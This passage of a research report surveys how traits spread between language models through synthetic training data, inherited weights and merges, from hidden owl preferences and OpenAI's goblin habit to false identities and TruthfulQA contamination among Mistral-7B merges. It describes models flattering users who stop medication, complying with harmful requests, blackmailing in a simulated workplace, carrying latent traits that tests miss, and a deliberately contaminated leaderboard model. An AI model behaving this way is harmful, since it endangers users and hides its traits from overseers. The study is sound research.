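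Inheriting weights was not enough to amplify a trait. For hopelessness, supervised fine-tuning gave similarly mixed results whether each round started from the initial model or from the previous one. Document training without resets produced no amplification in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. If each model in a chain on the Hub inherits both weights and data from the one before, a trait should therefore mostly hold or fade as long as developers train on ordinary answers. The risk of amplification is greater if they repeatedly build preference data that marks the newest model's answers as preferred.

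The LessWrong summary calls resetting the weights the cleanest defence, but probably unrealistic for companies that want each version to build on the last. On the Hub, a developer who goes back to the original base model resets the weights without meaning to.

### Why growth is easier to notice

Traits that grew usually damaged the model's writing. One model with the luck trait ended up answering in strings of clovers and sparkles, and the judge gave it nearly the maximum score for luck. A misaligned Qwen3-32B wrote short, repetitive insults. Coherence scores stayed higher under DPO, but the average sentence was much shorter by the fourth round.

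The small sample is a likely reason the trait grows in the supervised runs. In a set of 30 answers, a few stock phrases can appear often by chance, and the next model uses them more. Rarer ways of writing drop out of the sample, so the next model can't learn them. The trait grows by crowding out everything else, including useful advice. This is a form of model collapse, in which models trained on generated text over many rounds lose variety and quality. The decline gives some protection against the trait spreading, because few developers would publish a model whose answers are full of clovers, and fewer would train on its output.

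Sycophancy was a worrying exception. The amplified models became repetitive but stayed fluent on the surface, and they praised users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

A trait that holds steady gives no such warning. If B flatters users as much as A does, a developer who compares the two will find no change, and the same is true at every later link. The model's benchmark scores may not fall either. This is a particular problem in a weight-and-data chain, because developers naturally compare a new model with the one they started from, which already has the trait. They would have to compare the new model with Heron, or train a control student, to see the trait.

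### A hidden signal over ten generations

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, ran data-only chains, in which only numbers passed between models. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls. Each teacher wrote 30,000 number lists. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the lists that passed the usual filter, had it write the next set, and repeated this to the tenth generation.

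They then asked each model to choose an animal, first with Qwen's default system prompt and then with an empty one. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned owls, combined over the three chains:

| Model | Default system prompt | Empty system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 100% | 80% |
| First students | 55.6% | 1.1% |
| Tenth generation | 21.1% | 0% |

The original Qwen model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers under the default prompt. Most of the loss came in the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. After that, each generation kept on average 86% of the previous generation's rate up to the fifth, and 93% from the fifth to the tenth.

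The tenth-generation students still carried something that could produce the trait, despite the zero in the last column. Vo and colleagues measured how these students' activations differed from those of the original Qwen model, then added that difference to the original model as it wrote. With an empty system prompt, the original model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers. A developer who tested one of these students without the default prompt would have found no sign of the trait. Nobody has tested whether a student can pass on the trait when its own behaviour no longer shows it.

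The three chains were not typical. The team chose two of the teachers because most of their number lists passed the filter. Another teacher, trained in the same way, included words in so many answers that only 444 of its 30,000 passed, and its students acquired almost none of the preference. To check whether the small dataset was responsible, Vo and colleagues trained students on 444 lists from a successful teacher. These students had an owl rate of 3.9%, compared with 36.7% for students trained on the full dataset, and close to the original model's 2.5% on the same questions.

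### How much survives each round

The course of a chain depends on how much of a trait's excess each student keeps. The excess is the amount by which a model shows the trait more than a comparable model without it. If the excess starts at *e*₀ and a share *r* survives each round, then after *k* rounds it is

*e*ₖ = *e*₀*r*ᵏ

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Heron flatters users in 10% of its answers and A does so in 60%, an excess of 50 percentage points. If 80% of the excess remains after each round, about 33% of it (0.8⁵) remains after five. The fifth model then flatters users in about 26% of its answers, about 16 points more than Heron.

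Measurements of a single round vary widely. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) used steering vectors to make teachers less likely to refuse harmful requests, then trained students with the same base on the teachers' answers to 1,000 harmless questions. In *open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) used popular open models that already had unwanted traits as teachers, and trained students from other model families on the teachers' answers to general prompts.

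| Trait | Teacher and student | Share of excess kept in one round |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, same base | 32–61% with moderate or strong steering |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Llama-2-7B-Chat, same base | Near zero with mild steering, 25–32% with strong |
| False claims about topics censored in China | Qwen3.5-9B to Llama-3.2-3B | About 79% |
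| Blackmail in a simulated workplace | Gemma 4 31B to Nemotron 3 Super | About 22% |
| Blackmail in a simulated workplace | Gemma 4 31B to Qwen3.5-9B-Base | About zero |

The percentages in the last three rows are calculated from Conmy's reported rates, with the untrained student as the baseline. The censorship result is close to the invented 80%. It came from a dataset of 20,000 examples, from which a classifier had removed only four as sensitive. These students had different base models from their teachers, so the traits probably spread through hints in the text.

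The share kept may also change along the chain. In König and colleagues' Qwen experiment, a teacher that complied with 92% of harmful requests produced a student that complied with 60%. A teacher at 59% produced a student at 25%, and a teacher at 23% produced one at 12%. If students passed on the trait as steered teachers with similar rates did, compliance would fall from 92% to 12% in three rounds, compared with 6% for the control student. This is a rough extrapolation, because König and colleagues tested only one round. In Vo and colleagues' chains, by contrast, the share kept rose as the trait weakened.

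### When carriers multiply

A fading trait can still reach more models if each carrier's data trains several others. Suppose an average carrier's data trains *n* new models, and a share *q* of them keep the trait. One carrier leads to *nq* carriers in the next round and (*nq*)ᵏ after *k* rounds. The number of carriers grows only if *nq* is greater than 1.

With invented values of *n* = 3 and *q* = 0.25, *nq* is 0.75 and the trait tends to die out. If *q* is 0.5 instead, *nq* is 1.5 and one carrier leads to about eight carriers in the fifth round. A popular dataset can make up for poor transmission. If *n* is 20, the trait spreads even when only one student in ten keeps it.

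Fading eventually limits this growth. Suppose each student that keeps the trait has 80% of its teacher's excess, and a model stops counting as a carrier when its excess falls below 10 points. A's excess of 50 points would shrink to 10.5 by the seventh round and 8.4 by the eighth. With *nq* = 1.5 until then, there would be about 17 carriers in the seventh round and none in the eighth.

The average *n* also doesn't show how unevenly datasets are used on the Hub. If one carrier in 100 writes a dataset that trains 200 models and the other 99 write nothing, *n* is still 2 on average, but most chains end immediately. The few that continue could reach hundreds of models within a round or two.

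### Several lineages and one pool of data

Developers also combine text from many models, so a trait from one model may be diluted in a shared pool before it reaches students. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) studies *K* developers who repeatedly retrain on a mixture of their original data and a pool to which all their models contribute equally. Training on the pool exposed models to concepts missing from their own data, but it also made their performance on shared tasks more alike.

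If only one of those models has a trait and a share α of each training set comes from the pool, that model supplies α/*K* of the data. With 10 developers (*K* = 10) and α = 0.5, that is 5%. Vu and colleagues didn't measure whether a behavioural trait would survive such dilution.

Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, treats a shared pool as an epidemic. Datasets contaminate the models that train on them, and those models contaminate further datasets. The reproduction number is

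R₀ = √( β_D β_M / [(γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M)] )

Contamination spreads if R₀ is above 1. Wang's baseline rates are per month:

| Rate | Baseline value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Models contaminate datasets, β_D | 0.216 | Partly fitted to six estimates of the share of AI text on the web |
| Datasets contaminate models, β_M | 0.340 | Assumed frequency of training and exposure to web data |
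| Developers clean datasets, γ_D | 0.099 | Published detector accuracy times an assumed share of platforms using detectors |
| Developers retrain models on clean data, γ_M | 0.060 | Rough estimate |
| Datasets go out of use, μ_D | 0.020 | Assumed |
| Models go out of use, μ_M | 0.030 | Assumed |

These values give R₀ = 2.62. The formula has a square root because contamination spreads between models in two steps, from a model to a dataset and from that dataset to another model. The quantity comparable to *nq* is therefore R₀², or about 6.9 newly contaminated models for each model contaminated at the start.

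Only β_D has been fitted to observations, and the data behind it are thin. The last of the six estimates, 74% in April 2025, is a projection. Growth in AI text accounts for about 0.10 of the rate, and the rest comes from adding back the assumed γ_D and μ_D. The results, which Wang presents as illustrations, range from R₀ = 1.10 in an optimistic scenario to 6.63 in a pessimistic one.

The model also describes quality loss rather than the spread of a trait. Wang calls a model contaminated when it has trained on enough synthetic text to lose quality, but *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out that a student can acquire a trait without performing any worse. A widely used dataset could therefore have a high *nq* for quality loss and a low one for flattery, or the reverse. No one has measured *n* or *q* for a behavioural trait on the Hub.

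In Wang's separate experiments with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, diluting the generated text with real text prevented most of the loss in quality. After seven rounds of training fresh copies only on generated text, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, rose from 33.5 to 126.9. When half of each training set was real text, it reached only 35.9. Wang did not fit the epidemic model to these runs or use them to test whether real text dilutes a preference or a misaligned disposition as effectively.

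## Goblins, verbal habits and false identities: quirks that passed between models

The chains of retraining were laboratory experiments. Among released models, the traits people have seen spread are mostly odd words, stock characters and wrong names. Models pick these up from the visible text of their training data.

### How OpenAI's models came to mention goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher at the company had seen it use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked that the investigation into the complaints cover those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but these increases did not seem alarming at the time.

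The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time staff found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT users could choose, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The system prompt was only part of the cause. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. OpenAI had created a reward to encourage the Nerdy style. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins, which nobody had intended.

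OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the words spread to other answers as well. As training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which answers generated during reinforcement learning became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model more likely to use the words again. A search of the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

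OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

The case is good evidence that a habit can pass by accident from one released model to the next, but it doesn't fully show how. GPT-5.5 could have learned the habit from the mentions of goblins in its fine-tuning data. However, OpenAI does not report training a copy without those examples or say which weights GPT-5.5 started from, so we can't separate the effect of the reused text from that of the reward or of inherited weights.

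All of this happened inside one company, which took months to find the cause even though it could search its own user traffic, rewards and training data. If a popular fine-tune on the Hub had the same habit, developers who trained on its output might notice the goblins, but they would have no reward records to search and often no record of which model generated their data.

### Telling models apart by their writing

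Most of a model's verbal habits are harder to notice than goblins, but a program can still detect them. Sun, Yin and colleagues gave several models the same prompts and collected 11,000 responses from each for *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025). They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses per model to identify which model had written a response, then tested it on the rest. With five chat models, including ChatGPT and Claude, it was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

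Much of the difference is in word choice. When Sun and colleagues removed the punctuation and formatting from each response and shuffled its words, a classifier trained on the scrambled text was still 88.9% accurate. When they had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the responses, accuracy was 91.4%. NovaSky used the same model to tidy up QwQ's reasoning traces for Sky-T1. The paraphrasing result suggests much of a teacher's style can survive such rewriting, although they tested ordinary chat, not reasoning traces.

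They then tested whether models acquire these habits from synthetic data by fine-tuning the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on UltraChat, a dataset generated by ChatGPT. The classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. Guessing would score 50%, so the classifier lost about four-fifths of its advantage over chance. Although the two models have unrelated weights, training on the same teacher's outputs made their writing more alike.

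In a companion experiment, the chat versions of Llama and Gemma each answered the UltraChat prompts, and Sun and colleagues trained one copy of the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B on each set of answers. A classifier could tell the two copies' writing apart 98.9% of the time. Since the copies had the same starting weights and had seen the same prompts, the difference must have come from the answers they were trained on.

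The 98.9% figure measures how much the two students differed, not how closely each resembled its own teacher. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) measured that resemblance more directly. It identified ten characteristic sequences of parts of speech for each candidate teacher and looked for them in students' answers to new questions. Students reproduced their own teacher's sequences more than those of the other candidates.

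A model's visible style can depend much more on its teacher than on its base model. Even Qwen2.5-7B and its own chat version can be told apart with 96.8% accuracy.

### Models that give the wrong name

Some models introduce themselves as another company's product. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 answered "hi" by introducing itself as Claude and that DeepSeek V3 called itself ChatGPT. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2026, 11 of 41 tested models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI.

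A larger survey suggests that many models occasionally misidentify themselves but few do so persistently. *Who do LLMs self-identify as?*, another LessWrong post from 2026, asked 190 models eight short questions in eight languages, five times each and with no system prompt. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once. The median model did so in less than 1% of its answers, but the overall rate was about 8%, so a minority of models must have given most of the wrong answers.

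There are several possible explanations, and different ones probably apply to different models.

Through distillation, a developer may have trained the model on another assistant's output, including answers in which that assistant gave its name. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. This would fit the survey's results for three of Moonshot's Kimi models, which named Claude in about 95–100% of their wrong answers. However, the accusation comes from a competitor, and neither it nor the wrong names show which text went into Kimi's training.

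In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) treat false identity as a measure of distillation. Under persistent questioning, the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B falsely identified itself at a rate of 0.208, compared with 0.001 for its chat version. Lee and colleagues conclude that base models are more heavily distilled. But the chat version started from the base model's weights, so it was also shaped by any distilled text in the base model's training. A simpler explanation is that chat training taught it to give the right name. If so, a model can pass this test and still have learned a great deal from another company's assistant.

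After ChatGPT's release, the web filled with descriptions and transcripts of it. A model that learned how AI assistants talk from those pages could easily learn to call itself ChatGPT. This would also explain why the wrong name often depends on the language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in response to one Chinese prompt and DeepSeek in response to another. Chinese web pages that quote DeepSeek are a more likely cause than Anthropic secretly training on DeepSeek's output. The Chinese company iFlytek gave a similar explanation when its Spark model directed a user to an OpenAI link (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, 2024).

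This explanation overlaps with distillation, because a ChatGPT transcript on a web page is still text that ChatGPT wrote. If a developer unknowingly collects it as training data, the name has spread by accident.

A model can't look up who made it, so it may invent a plausible name. Li and colleagues favoured this explanation after finding false identities in about a quarter of 27 models. These models' answers to other questions differed clearly from those of the models they claimed to be, which is good evidence that they were not the same models under new names. They may still have been trained on some of another model's text, since a model can learn a name from a few examples without copying the other model's whole way of writing.

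Invention is a better explanation when the wrong names vary. In the 190-model survey, Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but those names covered more than a dozen identities. Zheng and colleagues found that a Baidu model attributed itself to "OpenCore AI", a developer that none of the other models named.

A wrong developer name may also be partly true. One of the 11 models in Zheng and colleagues' count produced output that named DeepSeek as its developer, but the German company TNG had built it from DeepSeek's weights.

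Public datasets on the Hub already contain models' false claims about their identity. In *lfm2.5 8b a1b 506x*, a Liquid AI model says yes when asked whether OpenAI made it. In a related dataset, *Traces of LLM*, the model responds to the same question by claiming to belong to the GPT-4 family, although it correctly names Liquid AI when asked about Google. These are leading questions, so the answers don't show what the model would say unprompted. But a student trained on either dataset could learn to credit OpenAI, and anyone who relied on that answer to identify its teacher would pick the wrong company.

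### Stock characters as traces of a teacher

No published study seems to have traced a verbal habit from one named open-weight fine-tune to another through a dataset. The closest case involves a fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez.

*The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes how Dr. Rodriguez turned up in an earlier project of Brzozowski's. That project developed a way to recover what a model learned in fine-tuning by comparing the probabilities it gives to possible next words. When the researchers applied it to models fine-tuned on synthetic data, she kept appearing across five unrelated subjects. She came from Claude Sonnet, which had written the training data and used her as its default expert.

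This establishes most of the route by which a trait could spread between models on the Hub. A teacher had a habit that nobody had asked for, the habit entered the datasets, and the students acquired it. It stayed in the data until someone examined the students with a special tool. But the teacher was a closed model, and the account does not cover whether the name spread to models trained on the students' output.

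The names of stock characters can also help to date a teacher model. Brzozowski and Chung gave each of nine Claude models 30 prompts asking for an invented expert. Claude Sonnet 4 used the name Elena Vasquez in 66% of its responses, compared with 6% for Sonnet 4.6. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to use Aris Thorne, and OpenAI's models often used Elara Voss. A fine-tune that keeps using the name Elena Vasquez may therefore have learned from Claude text from a particular period.

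These names become weaker evidence that a model was trained on Claude-written data as they spread online. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records with invented journals and false dates on Zenodo, a public research archive. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers. A model trained on enough recent web pages could pick up the name without any Claude-written dataset.

The phrase "as an AI" can be hard to trace even when a model's makers know what it was built from. In the Hub discussion *Does it say "as an AI"?*, jackboot asked the makers of a fine-tune whether they had filtered the phrase from its training data. One of them replied that they had not deliberately included it, but that the model was based on Llama and Orca and might have the same safety behaviour. Llama was the source of the model's weights, and Orca was a style of training data written by OpenAI models.

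### The lighthouse keeper in four companies' models

Models can share a habit even if none of them learned it from the others. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write a story, 5,000 times each. At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Elara", "keeper" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and more than half had a lighthouse.

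The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its OLMo 3 models, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the source of the words. The words were rare in novels and web text. They were more common in the 78,958 stories used after pretraining, but only about 3,053 of those stories (3.8%) contained any. "Elias" appeared 52.7 times per million words in those stories and 2,428 times per million in the four models' own stories.

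A small share of the training data may therefore be enough to establish a strong habit, so diluting a teacher's text may not dilute its traits in proportion. The words were more frequent in stories used for preference training (8.0%) and reinforcement learning (10.9%) than for supervised fine-tuning (3.0%). Roe and colleagues also found that preference training amplifies traits. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content favoured these harmless stories, but they did not retrain a model to test this.

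In Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named Elias Thorne?*, they also suggest that four companies' models may share the habit because many laboratories reuse the same datasets. One such dataset is WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with a chatbot built on GPT-3.5. WildChat is an uncertain source, though, since only 2.6% of the OLMo stories derived from it contained one of the words. If some other common dataset is responsible, the four models learned the habit from that dataset rather than from one another.

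### Family trees built from overused words

Despite these complications, shared word habits contain enough information to group models. Paech (2026), in *Antislop*, reports that some phrases are over 1,000 times more frequent in model output than in human writing. Paech's *Slop Forensics Toolkit* (2025) uses such phrases to draw family trees:

1. Each model writes a set of stories or other texts, and a program lists the words and phrases it overuses.
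2. The program turns each list into a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every phrase on the model's list.
3. PHYLIP, a program that biologists use to compare species, looks for the tree that explains those rows with the fewest changes.

Suppose models P and Q overuse "lighthouse" but R and S do not. The habit needs to have arisen only once if P and Q share a branch, but twice if the tree separates them, so this word counts in favour of grouping P and Q. The program weighs every word this way.

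Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) built trees from the overall similarity of models' outputs. The trees captured known relationships among 111 open and 45 closed models, so a model's writing reflects something about its origins.

A species in a biological tree normally has one line of descent, but a fine-tune has two, one through its weights and one through its training data. A tree based on word habits would probably place the Llama and Gemma students of ChatGPT in Sun and colleagues' experiments close together, and could place the two Qwen students far apart. Such a tree would be a reasonable guide to a student's teacher but a poor guide to its starting weights.

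Similarity also doesn't show which model influenced the other. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without ChatGPT's responses, then had it assign those responses to one of the remaining models. It attributed 55.9% of them to Microsoft's Phi-4. But Phi-4 was the newer model, and its developers had trained it on a large amount of synthetic text, so any influence probably ran from ChatGPT to Phi-4.

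### From visible quirks to hidden or harmful traits

These cases show that traits do spread accidentally through training text, and that developers can miss even an obvious one for months. They also show that people can notice a quirk without finding where it came from. In sananaamir's *Unrelated Response To A Question*, a discussion on the Hub, a user reported that Hugging Face's chatbot had answered a question about its own model with a link to OpenAI research. Someone replied that open models hallucinate their creators, and the user closed the discussion.

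A shared quirk is useful evidence that text from one model, or from a common source, reached another model. The student could also have learned a harmful trait if that text showed it openly, but the quirk is poor evidence that this happened, partly because harmful traits may appear much less often. In a hypothetical dataset of 50,000 answers, a verbal tic that occurs in 2% of them gives the student 1,000 examples. If the teacher gives dangerous advice only when asked about stopping medication, and the dataset has ten such questions, the student gets at most ten examples of that advice and could easily learn the tic without learning to give the advice.

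Quirks are even weaker evidence of hidden signals, which usually pass only between models that share a base, as the number-sequence experiments showed. Kimi could learn to call itself Claude from ordinary text with little risk of picking up a hidden signal. An absence of visible quirks is not reassuring either, since two fine-tunes of the same Qwen base might share no unusual words and still be at greater risk.

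Removing a quirk can also make other problems harder to find. Paech's tools can suppress more than 8,000 overused patterns, and OpenAI filtered the creature words from its training data. Both are sensible ways to fix an annoying habit. But a developer who deletes every mention of goblins from a borrowed dataset does nothing about the teacher's other traits, and removes a clue that could have helped the next user identify the teacher.

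## Benchmark contamination among Mistral-7B derivatives

Benchmark contamination occurs when a model trains on questions from a test later used to evaluate it, so its score overstates its ability. Copied test questions are easier to trace through the Hub than verbal habits. In late 2023 and early 2024, questions from public tests got into the training data of several fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI. Other developers merged and retrained those fine-tunes. Dozens of models came under suspicion because of their ancestry alone, including some whose developers didn't know about the contaminated data.

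### TruthfulQA questions in two popular datasets

Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that averaged each model's scores on six tests. TruthfulQA has 817 questions for which a common misconception is a tempting answer, Winogrande tests whether a model can choose which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. The others were ARC (science), HellaSwag (common sense) and MMLU (general knowledge).

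Developers trained many Mistral fine-tunes on UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 64,000 prompts and four answers to each from different models. The dataset's documentation, as reproduced in a user's copy named *UltraFeedback*, lists the TruthfulQA test among the sources of the prompts. Li and colleagues later found 811 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions in the dataset. These make up only about 1.3% of the prompts, so a developer who read a small sample could easily see none of them.

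In *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, the researcher natolambert warned the leaderboard's staff early on that Hugging Face's own Zephyr-7B-beta had been trained on UltraFeedback and had probably gained an unrealistic boost. Staff asked for a list of affected models and later closed the discussion for inactivity.

In December 2023 users raised the problem again in *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*. Nectar, another set of ranked answers, also contained TruthfulQA questions, and each record had a field giving the question's source. One participant listed ten suspect models, all from the leaderboard's top 20. Two of them, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct and a fine-tune of it, were false alarms, because SOLAR's makers had used a cleaned version of UltraFeedback.

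Staff ran an unfinished detection tool and reported contamination on at least TruthfulQA. They flagged the affected models by adding them to a list and hiding them from the default view.

### From Nectar to MistralTrix

In a Hub discussion about flagging MistralTrix-v1, the user kno10 reconstructed the longest documented chain. The last two models below come from another discussion, *Flagging models with incorrect tags*.

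```
TruthfulQA → Nectar (dataset)
  → LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO    trained on Nectar
  → trinity-v1                 merge that includes LeoScorpius
  → go-bruins-v2.1.1           built on trinity-v1
  → quantum-dpo-v0.1           built on go-bruins-v2.1.1
  → GML-Mistral-merged-v1      merge
  → MistralTrix-v1             fine-tune
  → neuronovo-7B-v0.2          fine-tune
  → neuronovo-7B-v0.3          fine-tune
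```

Only LeoScorpius had to train on the benchmark questions, because every later model could have inherited the effect through its weights. CultriX, the maker of MistralTrix, had fine-tuned an existing merge for about an hour on an Intel dataset and did not know that the merge's ancestors might be contaminated.

One link in the descent of GML-Mistral-merged-v1 from go-bruins is doubtful. The model's card lists quantum-v0.01 as a parent, but the evidence of descent from go-bruins is for quantum-dpo-v0.1. kno10 treated the two as the same model, and nobody in the discussion confirmed that they are.

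### From una-cybertron to Marcoroni, Garrulus and Turdus

The other well-documented chain includes a model that someone contaminated on purpose:

```
una-cybertron-7b-v2
  → MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling   merge
  → Marcoroni-7B-v3               trained on ranked answers
  → Marcoro14-7B-slerp            merge
  → NeuralMarcoro14-7B            built on that merge
  → Garrulus                      trained on Winogrande, on purpose
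  → NexoNimbus-7B                 merge
  → test2_3                       merge
```

The record supports this line of descent, but it doesn't show that the contamination began with una-cybertron. *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, a post by the developer rishiraj, suggested that it did. Another user then pointed out that Marcoroni descends from version 2 of una-cybertron, while staff had flagged version 3. The developer amended the post to say that the two versions had a dataset in common, which is grounds for suspicion but not proof.

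Marcoroni's makers said in *[FLAG] AIDC-ai-business/Marcoroni-7B-v3* that they had trained it only on parts of three public datasets, including Nectar and a version of UltraFeedback, after removing possible duplicates. YodelJudo, in *TruthfulQA contamination*, mentions a separate, cleaned edition of that UltraFeedback version, so the one Marcoroni's makers named probably still contained the test questions. Marcoroni could therefore have learned them from that dataset rather than from una-cybertron.

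The user who opened the Marcoroni discussion was suspicious because the makers had explained little about the model and had changed its card. Another user pointed out that Marcoroni scored about five points higher on TruthfulQA than its parent, but later offered an innocent explanation. TruthfulQA penalises a model for repeating falsehoods absorbed in pretraining, so any fine-tuning that makes the model rely less on its pretraining might raise the score.

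Marcoroni is an ancestor of NeuralMarcoro14-7B, by the developer Maxime Labonne. In January 2024, when NeuralMarcoro14-7B led the leaderboard, a group at the Berlin University of the Arts trained it with DPO for a few minutes on one graphics processor. The training data, according to *so whats the hypothesis?*, was 1,200 slightly modified Winograd sentences. The model card, *UDKai_Garrulus*, calls the result "intentionally contaminated" and reports that it was the first 7B model to average more than 75%.

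The contamination of Garrulus was deliberate and public, but others could still spread it by accident. HDiffusion, in *[ flag ] udkai/Garrulus*, asked staff to flag Garrulus so that nobody would merge it by mistake. Developers merged it anyway, along with Turdus, a milder version made with one pass through the data instead of two. MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, listed NexoNimbus-7B, a merge that used Garrulus, and test2_3, a merge that used NexoNimbus-7B. The descendants of Turdus included MergeTrix-7B, Blur-7b-v1.21 and a series of successive merges by one account. At that point, every 7B model with a higher average score than Labonne's NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated.

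### Why merging did not dilute the contamination

Many of these merges used spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), which combines two models along an arc instead of a straight line. If Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights and *t* sets the balance between them, the merged weights are

θ = [sin((1 − *t*)Ω) / sin Ω] θ₁ + [sin(*t*Ω) / sin Ω] θ₂

Two light fine-tunes of one base model have nearly the same weights, so Ω is small and the result is close to an ordinary weighted average.

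How much contamination a merged model inherits depends on which parents people choose. Suppose *c* is the change in weights that stores what a model learned from the test questions. An even merge with a clean sibling keeps *c*/2, and two more such merges leave *c*/8. But if both parents descend from the same contaminated model and still carry all of *c*, the merged model does too. Nobody measured *c* in these models, and a score need not rise in proportion to it.

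A participant in the December discussion described developers merging the highest-scoring models, training the results on more contaminated data and then merging those, until some models combined eight or more others. Contamination raised a model's score, and high scores attracted people looking for models to merge, so two contaminated models were more likely to end up in the same merge than two models picked at random.

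### What each kind of evidence established

The discussions often used "contaminated" for several quite different findings:

| Evidence | What it established | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of datasets | UltraFeedback and Nectar contain TruthfulQA questions | How much they raise a model's score |
| Staff's test of models | Suspect models showed signs of having trained on TruthfulQA | Which dataset or ancestor was responsible |
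| Authors' statements | Garrulus and Turdus trained on modified Winogrande questions, and Marcoroni on parts of UltraFeedback and Nectar | Whether Marcoroni's parts included the test questions |
| Descent | MistralTrix, NexoNimbus and many others have suspect ancestors | How much of the effect survived in each |
| Unusual scores | Marcoroni and LeoScorpius each gained about five points on TruthfulQA | Whether something else in their training caused the gain |

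A control would have helped. Nobody in these discussions retrained a suspect model on a cleaned copy of its dataset and compared the scores.

The chains may also be incomplete. One user ran a detection tool on trinity-v1 for GSM8K, with the original Mistral-7B as the reference, and got 0.95. Another participant had proposed manually checking any result above 0.9. TruthfulQA questions in Nectar can't explain a high result on a mathematics test, so trinity-v1 may have had another source of contamination that nobody traced.

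### Authors who disputed the flags

CultriX asked how anyone knew that MistralTrix's parents were contaminated, since the discussion linked from their flags mentioned neither model. Staff could not determine the reason for the flags and thought they might have linked the wrong discussion, or that someone had edited a comment. CultriX complained of a "guilty until proven innocent" approach but withdrew the remark after learning that staff had not flagged MistralTrix and had hidden it only because it was a merge. CultriX accepted that the chain back to Nectar, if correct, made contamination likely.

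In *flagged udkai/Garrulus (academic purposes)*, Garrulus's developer asked whether it still counts as contamination if a model trains on data related to one test and improves on three others. Staff answered that training on a test, or on a reworded copy of it, is contamination, but a better score after training on unrelated data is a legitimate gain.

Hromada (2024), in *udkai_Turdus*, asked readers to look at the five tests other than Winogrande before flagging the model. The average across those five had risen from 72.05 to 72.25, with ARC up by 2.0 points and TruthfulQA by 1.5, although GSM8K fell by 3.0. This does not answer the objection, because the leaderboard's average also included Winogrande. The gains on ARC and TruthfulQA are curious, but DPO itself could have caused them, since there was no control model trained in the same way on unrelated sentences.

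The maker of una-cybertron, fblgit, objected to flagging models for GSM8K contamination and compared it to the Salem witch trials. fblgit argued that staff would have to flag all of the top 50 7B models, including some that had really improved, and that it would be better to replace the test. Labonne agreed that GSM8K and TruthfulQA were poor tests but wanted staff to flag every affected model, including his own. He wrote that he was embarrassed to have "inadvertently spread contaminated models" and was rebuilding his merges from cleaner parents.

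Several users also preferred the flagged models for stories and dialogue. This preference is compatible with contamination, which makes a benchmark score unreliable but doesn't necessarily make the model worse.

### How users noticed, and why they missed some descendants

Users became suspicious when 7B models outranked models ten times their size, even though the larger models did better in some users' own tests. They could then trace the 7B models back to Nectar because many model cards named the parent models and training datasets. Few people would have checked a model's ancestry if its score had looked normal.

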